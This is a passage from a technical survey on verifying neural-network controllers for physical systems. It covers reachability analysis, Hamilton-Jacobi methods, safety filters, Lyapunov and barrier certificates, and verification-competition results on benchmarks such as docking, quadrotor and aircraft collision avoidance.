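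In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to nonlinear plants and found a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. The network now chose a heading between 0 and 2π, where both ends of the range mean "right". On the far side of the obstacle, the robot should drive right, away from it. The network had learned to output headings near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it must output π somewhere in between, which means "left" and sends the robot into the obstacle. The proof of safety still held because the robot started on the other side. If the designers had measured headings from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared on the side where the robot starts.

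For a quadrotor model with six state variables, Rober and colleagues needed to split R. An even grid took 15,625 pieces and 3,796 seconds. Handling the linear programs faster reduced that to 1,365 seconds. They got the largest speedup, to 28 seconds, by sampling states to see roughly where P lay and then splitting only the pieces that made the estimate too large.

### States that may fail and states that must succeed

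With disturbances, the same starting state can lead to several outcomes, so the trained policy has two kinds of backprojection set. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, define the *may-reach* set as the states from which at least one disturbance leads to the target, and the *must-reach* set as those from which every disturbance does. (They call both "backward reachable sets", although both assume the trained policy.)

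Suppose each step of the running example adds a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction, and the target is [−0.3, 0.3]. The trained policy can reach the target in one step from anywhere in [−0.8, 0.8], but it is guaranteed to do so only from [−0.4, 0.4]. From x = 0.6, the next state is between 0.2 and 0.4, depending on the disturbance.

A safety proof has to show that no initial state is in the may-reach set of an unsafe target, and a proof about goals has to show that every initial state is in the must-reach set of the goal. A safety proof can use an over-approximation of the may-reach set, which may make the proof harder to obtain but cannot make it invalid. A proof about goals needs an *under-approximation* of the must-reach set, one that contains only states certain to reach the goal, because an over-approximation could include states that miss it.

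Akinwande and colleagues compute the may-reach set with a version of the *DRIP* loop that also handles nonlinear plants. On a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables, this version took less time than the earlier method of Rober and colleagues and produced a set over 2,900 times smaller in volume. For the must-reach set, their most successful method samples states from the over-approximation and keeps those that forward analysis shows will reach the target. It then fits a large box among these states and confirms by forward analysis that the entire box reaches the target.

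Their method, FABRIC, follows the initial set forwards for most of the horizon and the target set backwards for the remaining steps. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe set at every step and the last one also avoids every may-reach set. It reaches its goal if the last forward set fits inside the must-reach set. Each analysis covers fewer steps this way, so its bounds loosen less. A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, so they ran at least three quarters of each horizon forwards.

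They compared FABRIC with the forward method from *Polyhedral Enclosures* on three systems. For the largest network on each, the times were as follows:

| System | Forward method, both properties | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, 4 state variables | 3 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| Car, 4 state variables | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Aircraft attitude, 6 state variables | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

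One run of forward analysis checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When proving both, FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the car, but took about twice as long on the aircraft and eight times as long on the cart. FABRIC is most useful when forward analysis is slow and only safety needs to be proved. Akinwande and colleagues trained their networks to imitate an existing controller, so these timings are not direct evidence about networks trained by reinforcement learning. The method itself does not depend on how a network was trained.

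### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability as a game

We can use R to check whether the worst permitted policy could fail. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from optimal control, checks whether a disturbance could make even the best permitted policy fail. It treats the problem as a game in which the control is chosen to keep the state out of the unsafe set and the disturbance is chosen to push it in.

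The method starts from a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from the unsafe set and is zero or negative inside it. The *value* V of a state is the smallest l that occurs during the run when both players play as well as possible. If V is positive, some policy can stay safe against every disturbance. If it is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure. For the running example with a disturbance w, the value for k+1 steps follows from the value for k steps:

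V(x, k+1) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(x + u + w, k) }

with V(x, 0) = l(x). For the unsafe set x ≥ 2, l(x) is 2 − x. If w can be as large as 0.7 in either direction, the control's best action is −0.5 and the disturbance's best reply is 0.7, so the state rises by 0.2 per step. After six steps, V(x, 6) = 0.8 − x, so the disturbance can force a failure from any x ≥ 0.8.

The trained policy does slightly worse than the best one, because below x = 1 it pushes down by less than the permitted 0.5:

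| Policy | States from which the disturbance can cause a failure within six steps |
|---|---|
| Best permitted policy | x ≥ 0.8 |
| Trained policy | x ≥ 0.6 |
| Worst permitted policy | x ≥ −5.2 |

From x = 0.7, for example, the best policy survives every disturbance for six steps, but the trained one can fail. A positive V therefore shows that safe control is possible, but not that a particular network is safe.

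In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer usually solves on a grid of states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car on a small race track, with five state variables for position, heading, speed and turning rate. The set of positions from which the car can stay on the track shrinks away from the edges as its speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. As with uniform splitting, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, three variables require a million grid points and six require a trillion.

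Wang and colleagues contrast this approach with set-based methods, which scale better. For zonotopes and some other shapes, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But these methods verify one given controller rather than finding every state that some controller could keep safe, and the wrapping effect makes their bounds progressively looser. A grid stores a value at each point instead of fitting a shape around the set, so it avoids wrapping and can represent curved boundaries and separate regions. However, the grid solver introduces numerical errors by replacing derivatives with differences between neighbouring points, and a strict proof would have to bound those errors too.

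### Applying the game to a trained controller

To verify a particular controller, the analyst fixes the policy and lets only the opponent choose. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, did this for controllers trained with a learned model of the plant, treating the model's error as the opponent's move. If a forward analysis found that a controller could reach an unsafe state, a backward analysis identified the starting states from which it was still safe. They estimated the limits on the model's error from held-out data, so their guarantee holds only if the true errors stay within those limits.

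The standard game also assumes that the controller knows the true state. A controller that relies on a camera has only an estimate. In November 2025, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, adapted the method to this case. They write the closed loop as

h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(x + e), d)

where f is the plant, d is the disturbance and e is the error in the estimated state. The policy is now part of the system, and the opponent picks both d and e.

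For a simple controller, the opponent's best choice can be computed exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the actions the network could take at each state, given the possible errors, and let the opponent choose any action within those bounds. Suppose the estimate in the running example can be wrong by up to 0.2. At x = 0.5, the policy receives an estimate between 0.3 and 0.7, so its action is between −0.35 and −0.15. That range is 0.2 wide, while the range of all permitted actions is 1 wide.

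They tested the method on an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula steers. They proved that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of the errors seen on simulated test images. When they widened the limits to cover 99.7%, the proof failed, and they found errors that would drive the aircraft off the runway. With other settings of the steering formula, the proof succeeded even with the wider limits. The limits come from simulated images, and the network may do worse on real ones.

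Lin and colleagues also compared their method with version 2.0 of the NNV toolbox. Both analysed the same network steering a rover around one obstacle, with errors of up to 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. NNV's set of states that might lead to a collision was 1.86 times as large as the new method's for a horizon of 0.5 seconds, and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Computing the sets for all horizons took about 15 minutes with NNV on 24 processor cores, and about 27 seconds with the new method on a graphics processor.

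The hardware differs, so the times are only a rough guide. The difference in size grew with the horizon, as expected from wrapping, because NNV enclosed its set in a box after every step. A slower NNV setting without those boxes still gave a set 2.04 times as large at one second, compared with 2.38 times with them, but it became impractical for longer horizons. The rover has only three state variables, which suits a grid. With six or more, the grid would be more likely than NNV to become impractical.

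In a related test with several obstacles, 10,000 random simulation runs from each point on the grid missed many unsafe states that the method had found.

### Safety filters

An engineer can also use a policy-independent set while the controller is running. A *safety filter* checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces any after which the system might not be able to stay safe. Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for switching between the proposed and fallback actions or blending them. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can supply both the monitor and the fallback policy, because V shows which states can be kept safe and which action raises V fastest.

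In the running example, suppose the disturbance is at most 0.3. The control can always outweigh it, so the system can stay safe indefinitely from any state below 2. The filter accepts an action u if x + u + 0.3 is less than 2, and otherwise applies −0.5. Below x = 1.2 it accepts every action, and at x = 1.5 it accepts only actions below 0.2. With the filter, even a policy that proposes 0.5 at every step never reaches the unsafe set. Under R, every state from 0 upwards counted as unsafe because a bad policy might fail from there, but the filter prevents that failure and rarely has to intervene. If the disturbance could be as large as 0.7, no filter would work, because the opponent could eventually push the state past 2 under any policy.

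A filter that intervenes only at the last moment can make a machine jerk back and forth if the policy keeps steering it toward the boundary. One remedy is a *control barrier function*, which measures the remaining safety margin. The filter uses it to keep the margin from shrinking too fast. Suppose the margin in the running example is 2 − x, there is no disturbance, and each step may use up at most half of the remaining margin. At x = 1.6 the margin is 0.4, so the filter limits the action to 0.2, whereas a last-moment filter would accept anything below 0.4. The filter then applies the allowed action closest to the one proposed. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a vehicle filter that tests 129 candidate actions at each decision and picks the closest one that meets such a condition.

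Many robots have too many state variables to compute V on a grid, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it. *CrossSafe* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can produce this approximation, and *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies a filter of this type to a robot hand. Like the policy that the filter supervises, a learned V may be wrong at states the training missed, so the filter must be verified separately before it can guarantee anything.

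*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make a policy perform worse, as engineers often assume it does. The paper calls a filter *perfect* if it changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which some policy can keep it safe. If training starts inside that set, every run stays there, however bad the policy is at first. A policy that is optimal under the filter also earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe without one. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, filtered training had no safety violations, and the final policies did at least as well as unfiltered ones.

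The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and has access to the true state. Suppose the state in the running example is 1.3 but the sensor reads 1.1. The filter accepts an action of 0.5, and with a disturbance of 0.3 the state becomes 2.1, which is unsafe. If the sensor can be wrong by at most 0.2, the filter can allow for this by accepting u only when its reading plus u is below 1.5, but it then rejects some safe actions. Computing the best possible safe policy for a controller that has only an estimate of the state is harder, and Lin and colleagues leave it for future work.

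## Proofs that hold for unlimited time

A proof over a finite horizon, such as 60 steps, does not cover later steps, and a task like keeping a pole upright has no fixed end time. Safety for unlimited time can be proved with an *invariant*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains the whole initial set and no unsafe states, the system stays safe forever.

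A bound on a single step can prove that a set is invariant. In the running example, every state in [−1, 1] moves to a state in [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside [−1, 1]. The same argument then applies to every later step.

The bound can be loose as long as it fits inside the set. Linear relaxation with slope 0 gives ±1, which is twice the true width but still fits. For the same system, interval arithmetic gives ±1.5, which does not fit and so proves nothing. Starting from a larger or smaller interval around zero doesn't help, because interval arithmetic always returns a wider one. Splitting the interval at zero solves the problem, because the bounds for the two halves, [−0.5, 1] and [−1, 0.5], both lie inside [−1, 1].

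If a bound only just fits within the safe limits, disturbances can push it past them. If each step adds a disturbance of up to 0.1, the exact bound grows to ±0.6 and still proves safety, but the slope-0 bound grows to ±1.1 and no longer does.

### Following the reachable sets until they repeat

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) gave the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a physical system safe for unlimited time. The method computes over-approximations of the reachable states, X(0), X(1), X(2), ..., and stops when some X(k) lies entirely within the union of the earlier sets. Every state in that union then leads to another state in the union, so the union is an invariant. If it contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. X(k) does not have to fit inside the set just before it, which helps with systems that move in cycles,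 such as a bouncing ball.

The policies choose from a short list of actions, such as "accelerate" and "decelerate". For each action, an integer program computes how far the next states extend along each direction in a fixed list. These limits define a flat-sided shape called a *template polyhedron*. A box uses only the directions of the axes, and an octagon adds the diagonals between them.

The choice of directions can determine whether the method ever stops. In the cruise-control test, a network controls a car that follows another car travelling at a constant 28 metres per second. Boxes bound the two positions separately without tracking the distance between the cars, so the bound soon included a crash. Octagons track the distance, but they also bound the absolute positions, which increase for as long as the cars drive, so no set ever falls within the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues therefore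 chose directions that track the distance and the difference in speed, and left the positions unbounded.

They did the same for a cart that balances a pole by moving left or right, where a tilt of more than 12 degrees is unsafe. Their directions ignore the cart's position, so the proof shows that the pole stays up but not that the cart stays on a track of limited length.

| System | State variables | Shape used | Controllers proved safe | Average time per proof |
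|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Box | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | Custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 6 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | Custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart and pole, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | Custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

Each network had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and each proof had to finish within 300 seconds. Training runs lasted at most 1,000 steps for the ball and the car, and 8,000 for the pole. The proofs therefore also show that these policies stay safe for longer than any run they trained on.

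Bacci and colleagues interpret the drop from 20 controllers to 5 as a loss of safety caused by the sensor error. That may be right, but their procedure cannot prove a controller unsafe, so some of the other 17 may be safe too.

### Looking several steps ahead

A system can be safe even if its set of safe states is not invariant. Suppose a closed loop has two state variables, a and b, and follows

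a' = 1.5b

b' = 0.5a

The variables a and b both start in [−1, 1], and the system is unsafe if either goes beyond ±2. The one-step argument fails because a safe state can lead to an unsafe one, as when b = 1.9 leads to a = 2.85. Over two steps, however, each variable is multiplied by 0.75, so the state two steps after a safe state is also safe. The first two states of every run are safe, since a is at most 1.5 after one step, and so every later state is safe as well.

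This argument is *k-induction* with k = 2. A k-induction proof shows that the first k states of every run are safe and that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe state. A larger k can prove more, but the verifier then has to analyse k steps together, as in symbolic reachability.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a related argument to show that a spacecraft makes progress towards a docking target. The state consists of the craft's position and velocity in a plane. They proved that, from each starting state, there is a k for which either the distance to the target or the speed has fallen by some minimum amount after k steps. If the craft never moved closer, its speed would have to keep falling until it was below zero, which is impossible. They could not prove that the distance shrinks at every step, because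 the craft sometimes moves away first.

The proof covers a square 50 metres wide, with velocities of up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. Mandal and colleagues divided these states into 71 pieces, which needed values of k from 1 to 12. Half the pieces took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes. This proves that the craft will at some point move towards the target, as long as it stays in the region. To prove that it docks, they would also have to show that it keeps getting closer.

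### Functions that prove safety

An invariant can be hard to describe as a list of shapes. A *certificate* instead describes it with a function that gives each state a number, together with conditions on how that number changes in one step. We write g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop.

A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system settles at a resting state x*. It has to satisfy two conditions for some κ between 0 and 1:

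- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

In the running example, V(x) = |x| meets both conditions on [−1, 1] with κ = 0.5. A *level set* is the set of all states with V at most c, for some constant c. V never rises, so each level set inside [−1, 1] is an invariant. V also shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step, so the state converges to zero. With a disturbance of up to w, a step takes V to at most 0.5V + w, so the level set V ≤ 1 remains invariant if w is at most 0.5.

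A *barrier function* h proves only that the system stays out of the unsafe set. It is zero or positive on the initial set and negative on every unsafe state, and for some α between 0 and 1 it satisfies

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

h may fall, but never below zero. For the unsafe set x ≥ 2, the function h(x) = 1.5 − x works with α = 0.5. A barrier function for a trained policy must meet the condition for the action the policy actually takes, which is a stricter requirement than for the *control* barrier functions used in safety filters, where only one permitted action has to meet it.

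Mandal and colleagues combine the two ideas in one function, V. It must be at most β on the initial set and at least a larger number α on the unsafe set. Outside the goal, wherever V is at most β, each step must lower V by at least ε. If the goal in the running example is [−0.1, 0.1], then V(x) = |x| works with β = 1, α = 2 and ε = 0.05, so the state reaches the goal without passing through the unsafe set. They trained such a function together with a docking policy and used it to prove that the craft docks and that it obeys a speed limit that decreases near the target.

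### Certificates for random disturbances

Under random disturbances, an unlucky series of pushes may be able to drive the system out of any useful invariant. A certificate can then show only that this is unlikely. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the *reach-avoid supermartingale* for this purpose. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one.) To prove that the system reaches a target with probability at least p, without first entering the unsafe set, V has to meet four conditions:

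1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 on the initial set.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some ε > 0 in one step.

For p = 0.9, V starts at 1 or below and must reach 10 before the system can be unsafe. A gambler who starts with one coin, in a game that never favours the gambler, has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever holding ten coins. The same bound applies to V, so it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The fourth condition also prevents a run from continuing forever, because V cannot keep falling by ε on average without going below zero. At least 90% of runs therefore reach the target safely, however long they take.

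The guarantee requires knowing the probability distribution of the disturbances, not just their limits. It also covers the system's behavior only until it reaches the target.

### The learner and the verifier

Engineers used to design certificates by hand or search for them among polynomials. Many now train a neural network to be the certificate. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the following loop as the state of the art for probabilistic reach-avoid proofs:

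1. Reinforcement learning produces an initial policy.
2. A *learner* trains a second network, V, with a penalty wherever V breaks a condition at a sampled state.
3. A *verifier* checks the conditions over the whole region.
4. If the check fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed. The learner adds them to its samples and trains again, often adjusting the policy as well.

The loop ends when the verifier accepts V or time runs out. The proof depends only on the final check, so the learner can use any method to find V.

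The verifier has to cover infinitely many states. Žikelić and colleagues check a grid of points and use *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function can change, to cover the states in between. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, then at each grid point the expected next value of V must be less than V − τK, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the plant and the policy. In the running example, with V(x) = |x|, these are 1, 1 and 0.5, so K is 2.5. Near the edge of the target [−0.1, 0.1], V falls by only about 0.05 per step, so τ has to be below 0.017. That takes about 60 grid points across [−1, 1]. An equally fine grid in four variables has 13 million.

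Part of this computation is needed because the bound leaves out the policy's feedback, which is also why interval arithmetic failed. The term L_f · (L_π + 1) equals 1.5, as if the policy pushed states apart, although the closed loop halves the distance between them.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on three systems with two state variables each. They certified reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3% for a simple linear system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a robot avoiding two obstacles. The policy and the certificate each had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each attempt had a three-hour limit.

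They then started from policies that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also change the policy, it certified the linear system at 96.7% and the obstacle task at 80.9%, but still failed on the pendulum. The failures with fixed policies could mean either that those policies were bad or that the search was too weak. The later certificates apply only to the repaired policies, not to the ones reinforcement learning had produced.

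### Raising the probability

A certificate for a higher probability has to be steeper. If the initial and unsafe sets are a distance of 1 apart, V has to rise from 1 to 10 over that distance for a probability of 90%, and from 1 to a million for 99.9999%. A steeper V has a larger Lipschitz constant and so needs a finer grid.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. To certify a probability of 99.9999%, the logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also computed tighter Lipschitz constants and refined the grid only where doing so could make a failed check succeed. With these changes, they certified probabilities as high as 99.9999%. An earlier version of their method, without the logarithm, certified a system with three state variables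 at 95%, but they did not try it on larger systems.

Other verifiers use linear relaxation and splitting instead of Lipschitz constants. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, but the conditions need to hold only on a level set, which is usually curved. Checking them on the whole box would often reject a valid certificate because of states in the corners. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove that, for each state in the box, either V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the level set, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. In continuous time, they also leave out a small region around the resting state, so the proof shows that every run enters that region but not that it settles at the resting state.

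### Whether certificates avoid the growth of error

The main weakness of step-by-step reachability is that each bound includes the slack of the one before. Certificates avoid this buildup over time, however long the system runs, because the verifier bounds only one step from each state and never uses the result as the start of another step.

The difficulty with a certificate is instead the size of the region where it must hold. A forward analysis has to cover only the states near the runs it follows. For example, the cart that Dutta and colleagues analysed started from a set 0.01 wide in each of four variables. A certificate for a region extending from −1 to 1 in each variable would have to hold across 1.6 billion times that volume.

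A certificate can still be worthwhile when reachability methods fail. Mandal and colleagues also tried several of these methods on the docking problem, and none worked. The forward reachable sets never ended up entirely inside the docking region. They then divided the states into cells and recorded which cells could lead to which. This produced apparent routes that circled forever or left the region. Each move in such a route was possible from some state in its cell, but a single run could not necessarily make all of them. A certificate avoids this problem because it requires every step from every state to lower the same function.

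The loop may also never find the function. Reinforcement learning may offer a starting point, because many of its algorithms already estimate a *value function*, which gives the expected total reward from each state under a policy, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable reward makes the value function a certificate for a policy that meets its specification with probability 1.

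Suppose the running example earns a reward of 1 at every step spent in [−0.1, 0.1], and each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by a tenth. The highest possible value is then 10. From x = 1, the policy takes four steps to reach the target, so the value is 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56. Over those steps, the difference between 10 and the value goes from 3.44 to 2.71, 1.9, 1 and 0. It falls at every step until the state reaches the target, as a certificate must.

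A learned value function is only an estimate, so it would still need checking over the whole region. Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly. They have not yet shown that the idea makes certificates easier to find for a system with continuous states.

### The size of recent certificates

Verifiers can now check larger networks. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified barrier functions with up to 512 neurons, the largest having hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128. In continuous time, the barrier condition involves the network's slope as well as its value, so they extended linear relaxation to bound both. On two smaller networks, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal, an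 older solver that works with the exact formulas. The new method verified the 512-neuron network in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time.

Network size did not determine how hard the check was. The 512-neuron barrier required 9,142 regions, while a 128-neuron barrier for a different system required more than three million regions and took 36 minutes. Vertovec and colleagues found that the regions had to be smallest where the barrier or its safety condition was close to zero. For the two of their six systems that include a control input, the result shows that some permitted action keeps the system safe. This would support a safety filter but does not certify a trained policy.

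The trained policies certified by the methods above still control small physical systems, with two to six state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports faster checks on graphics processors for six systems with disturbances, but warns that the computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become impractical. It suggests using the structure of systems made of many parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) addresses such systems, including lines of vehicles in which a disturbance to one vehicle must not grow as it passes to those behind.

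## What verification tools have proved about particular controllers

Most papers on reachability test a new method on examples that its designers chose. ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition introduced earlier, allows a fairer comparison because teams test their tools on a shared set of problems and the same hardware. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, each consisting of a plant, one or more trained networks, an initial set and a property to prove. The teams tune their own tools and can skip benchmarks. CORA's team attempted all 12, while immrax's attempted only five. The organisers do not rank the tools.

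The networks are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none takes more than 12 inputs. Most of them learned by imitation, which means that they copy the decisions of an existing controller:

| How the network learned | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Spacecraft docking, robot navigation |
| Imitation | Car following, unicycle, single pendulum, double pendulum, airplane, attitude control, aircraft collision avoidance, cart with a rotating weight (one network of three) |
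| Not stated | Quadrotor, cart and pole, the other two networks for the cart with a rotating weight |

The tools work the same way however a network was trained, so results on imitation-trained networks still show what the tools can do. They are weaker evidence of whether reinforcement learning produces networks that are easy to bound. The navigation benchmark was designed to study that question by comparing two ways of training the same robot.

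A year earlier, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same benchmarks with the same four tools plus NNV. The four tools' verdicts barely changed the following year. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach took 14 minutes instead of 40 on the double pendulum after its developers rewrote the code for Taylor models.

The tools usually disproved a false property quickly. Three of them each disproved the airplane benchmark's property in under seven seconds. JuliaReach did so by starting every variable at the top of its range, which makes the airplane drift too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. Cases are harder when no simulation fails but the tools still cannot find a proof.

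### A docking controller that nobody has verified

In the docking benchmark, reinforcement learning trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to steer a 12-kilogram spacecraft towards another craft. The plant has four state variables and linear equations. The spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away along each of two axes, moving at up to 0.28 metres per second along each. For 40 seconds, its speed in metres per second must obey

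speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

with the distance in metres, so it has to slow down as it approaches.

CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its bound on the reachable states grows very large over the 40 seconds, and CORA returned "unknown". JuliaReach also returned "unknown", but it found a proof in about seven seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities to 0.14 metres per second along each axis. The other two tools reported no result.

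The benchmark is difficult partly because some initial states are close to violating the speed limit. At the nearest corner of the initial set, the craft is 99 metres away and its speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. The fastest permitted start is 0.396, so an overestimate of 0.01 makes the proof fail. JuliaReach's proof halves the initial velocities, which lowers the fastest start to 0.198, less than half the limit. The proof therefore covers a quarter of the initial set by volume and leaves out the states closest to a violation.

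Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, the only specification of its kind in the competition. It may explain why a slightly loose bound fails, but it doesn't explain CORA's result, because the speed limit defines the unsafe set and a tool can compute the reachable states without it. The network and its repeated use more likely caused the explosion. Mandal and colleagues, whose docking problem appeared in the previous section, had similar trouble with forward reachability and turned to certificates.

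### One quadrotor, three tools

The quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables, tied with the airplane for the most. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and acts every 0.1 seconds. The quadrotor's three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Over a five-second horizon, it has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there.

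| Tool | Initial set | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Full | Verified | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Full, cut into 1,024 pieces | Verified | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | Full | Unknown | – |
| JuliaReach | A hundredth as wide in each of six variables | Verified | 10 s |

CORA was about a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the same server. JuliaReach could handle only a set with a trillionth of the full set's volume, although its simulations also suggested that the controller works. A researcher who had only JuliaReach might have concluded that a 12-variable system was too hard to verify.

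CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the double pendulum but CORA failed to, so CORA isn't the better tool in general. The double pendulum has only four state variables, which shows that the number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system will be for a given tool.

The number of decisions also affects how hard a controller is to verify. In the cart-and-pole benchmark, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the tool must follow 500 decisions, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA verified this benchmark only after its developers cut each starting range to 40% of its width. The smaller set has 2.6% of the original volume, which readers can easily miss when the entry in a results table reads "verified".

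### A collision-avoidance system and its pilot

In the aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, a small network tells a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot then picks an acceleration from a short list. There are nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is already descending towards it. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds.

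Instead of every sequence of choices the pilot could make, CORA and CROWN-Reach checked the two fixed habits described earlier, and they agreed on every verdict:

| Starting climb rate, feet per second | Pilot always takes the middle acceleration | Pilot always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
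| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

JuliaReach checked only the middle acceleration and got the same results.

We can reproduce the pattern by hand for the case where the networks advise the pilot to climb from the first second. The pilot may then accelerate at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, which are 8.05, 9.39 and 10.73 feet per second squared. At a climb rate of −22.5 and a starting separation of 129 feet, the middle acceleration keeps the aircraft at least 102.8 feet apart. With the lowest, the separation falls to 97.7 feet after three seconds. A difference of 1.3 feet per second squared in the pilot's response is therefore enough to change the result from a proof to a counterexample.

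At −25.5, even the strongest permitted acceleration leaves only 99.5 feet after two seconds, and the aircraft cannot pass through the forbidden zone within a second, so no network could have met the specification from there. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would classify this as a state from which no controller can avoid the forbidden zone. The falsified verdicts at −25.5 and −28.5 are therefore not evidence of how good these networks are.

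A falsified verdict doesn't mean a near miss either, because the ten seconds end while the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so they may have time to separate again. One failing run is enough to refute the full specification at −22.5, but the proofs for the two habits at −19.5 don't quite establish it. A pilot who mixes strong and weak responses could receive different advisories and fly a path that neither proof covers.

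### The ACAS Xu networks

VerticalCAS is an open-source stand-in for part of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) introduced it and its counterpart, HorizontalCAS, because some of the real systems were not public. The stand-ins' neural networks represent the solutions of a decision problem with known probabilities. The paper used reachability to verify that both stand-ins are safe. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) set up a similar forward analysis, over a fixed horizon, for a neural version of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft.

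The networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu did worse. Its designers computed a large table of advisories by dynamic programming, which works out the best action from a known model instead of learning it by trial and error. They then trained 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. These networks became a standard test for verifiers, but most studies checked only single decisions, such as whether the system orders a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the aircraft ever collide.

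They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided the unsafe states into small pieces by position, speed and heading. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have lost vertical separation.
2. For each piece and each of the five possible advisories, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The equations are linear while the turn rate is fixed, so this step is exact.
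3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the networks at each grid point, keeping only the points where the networks really give that advisory.
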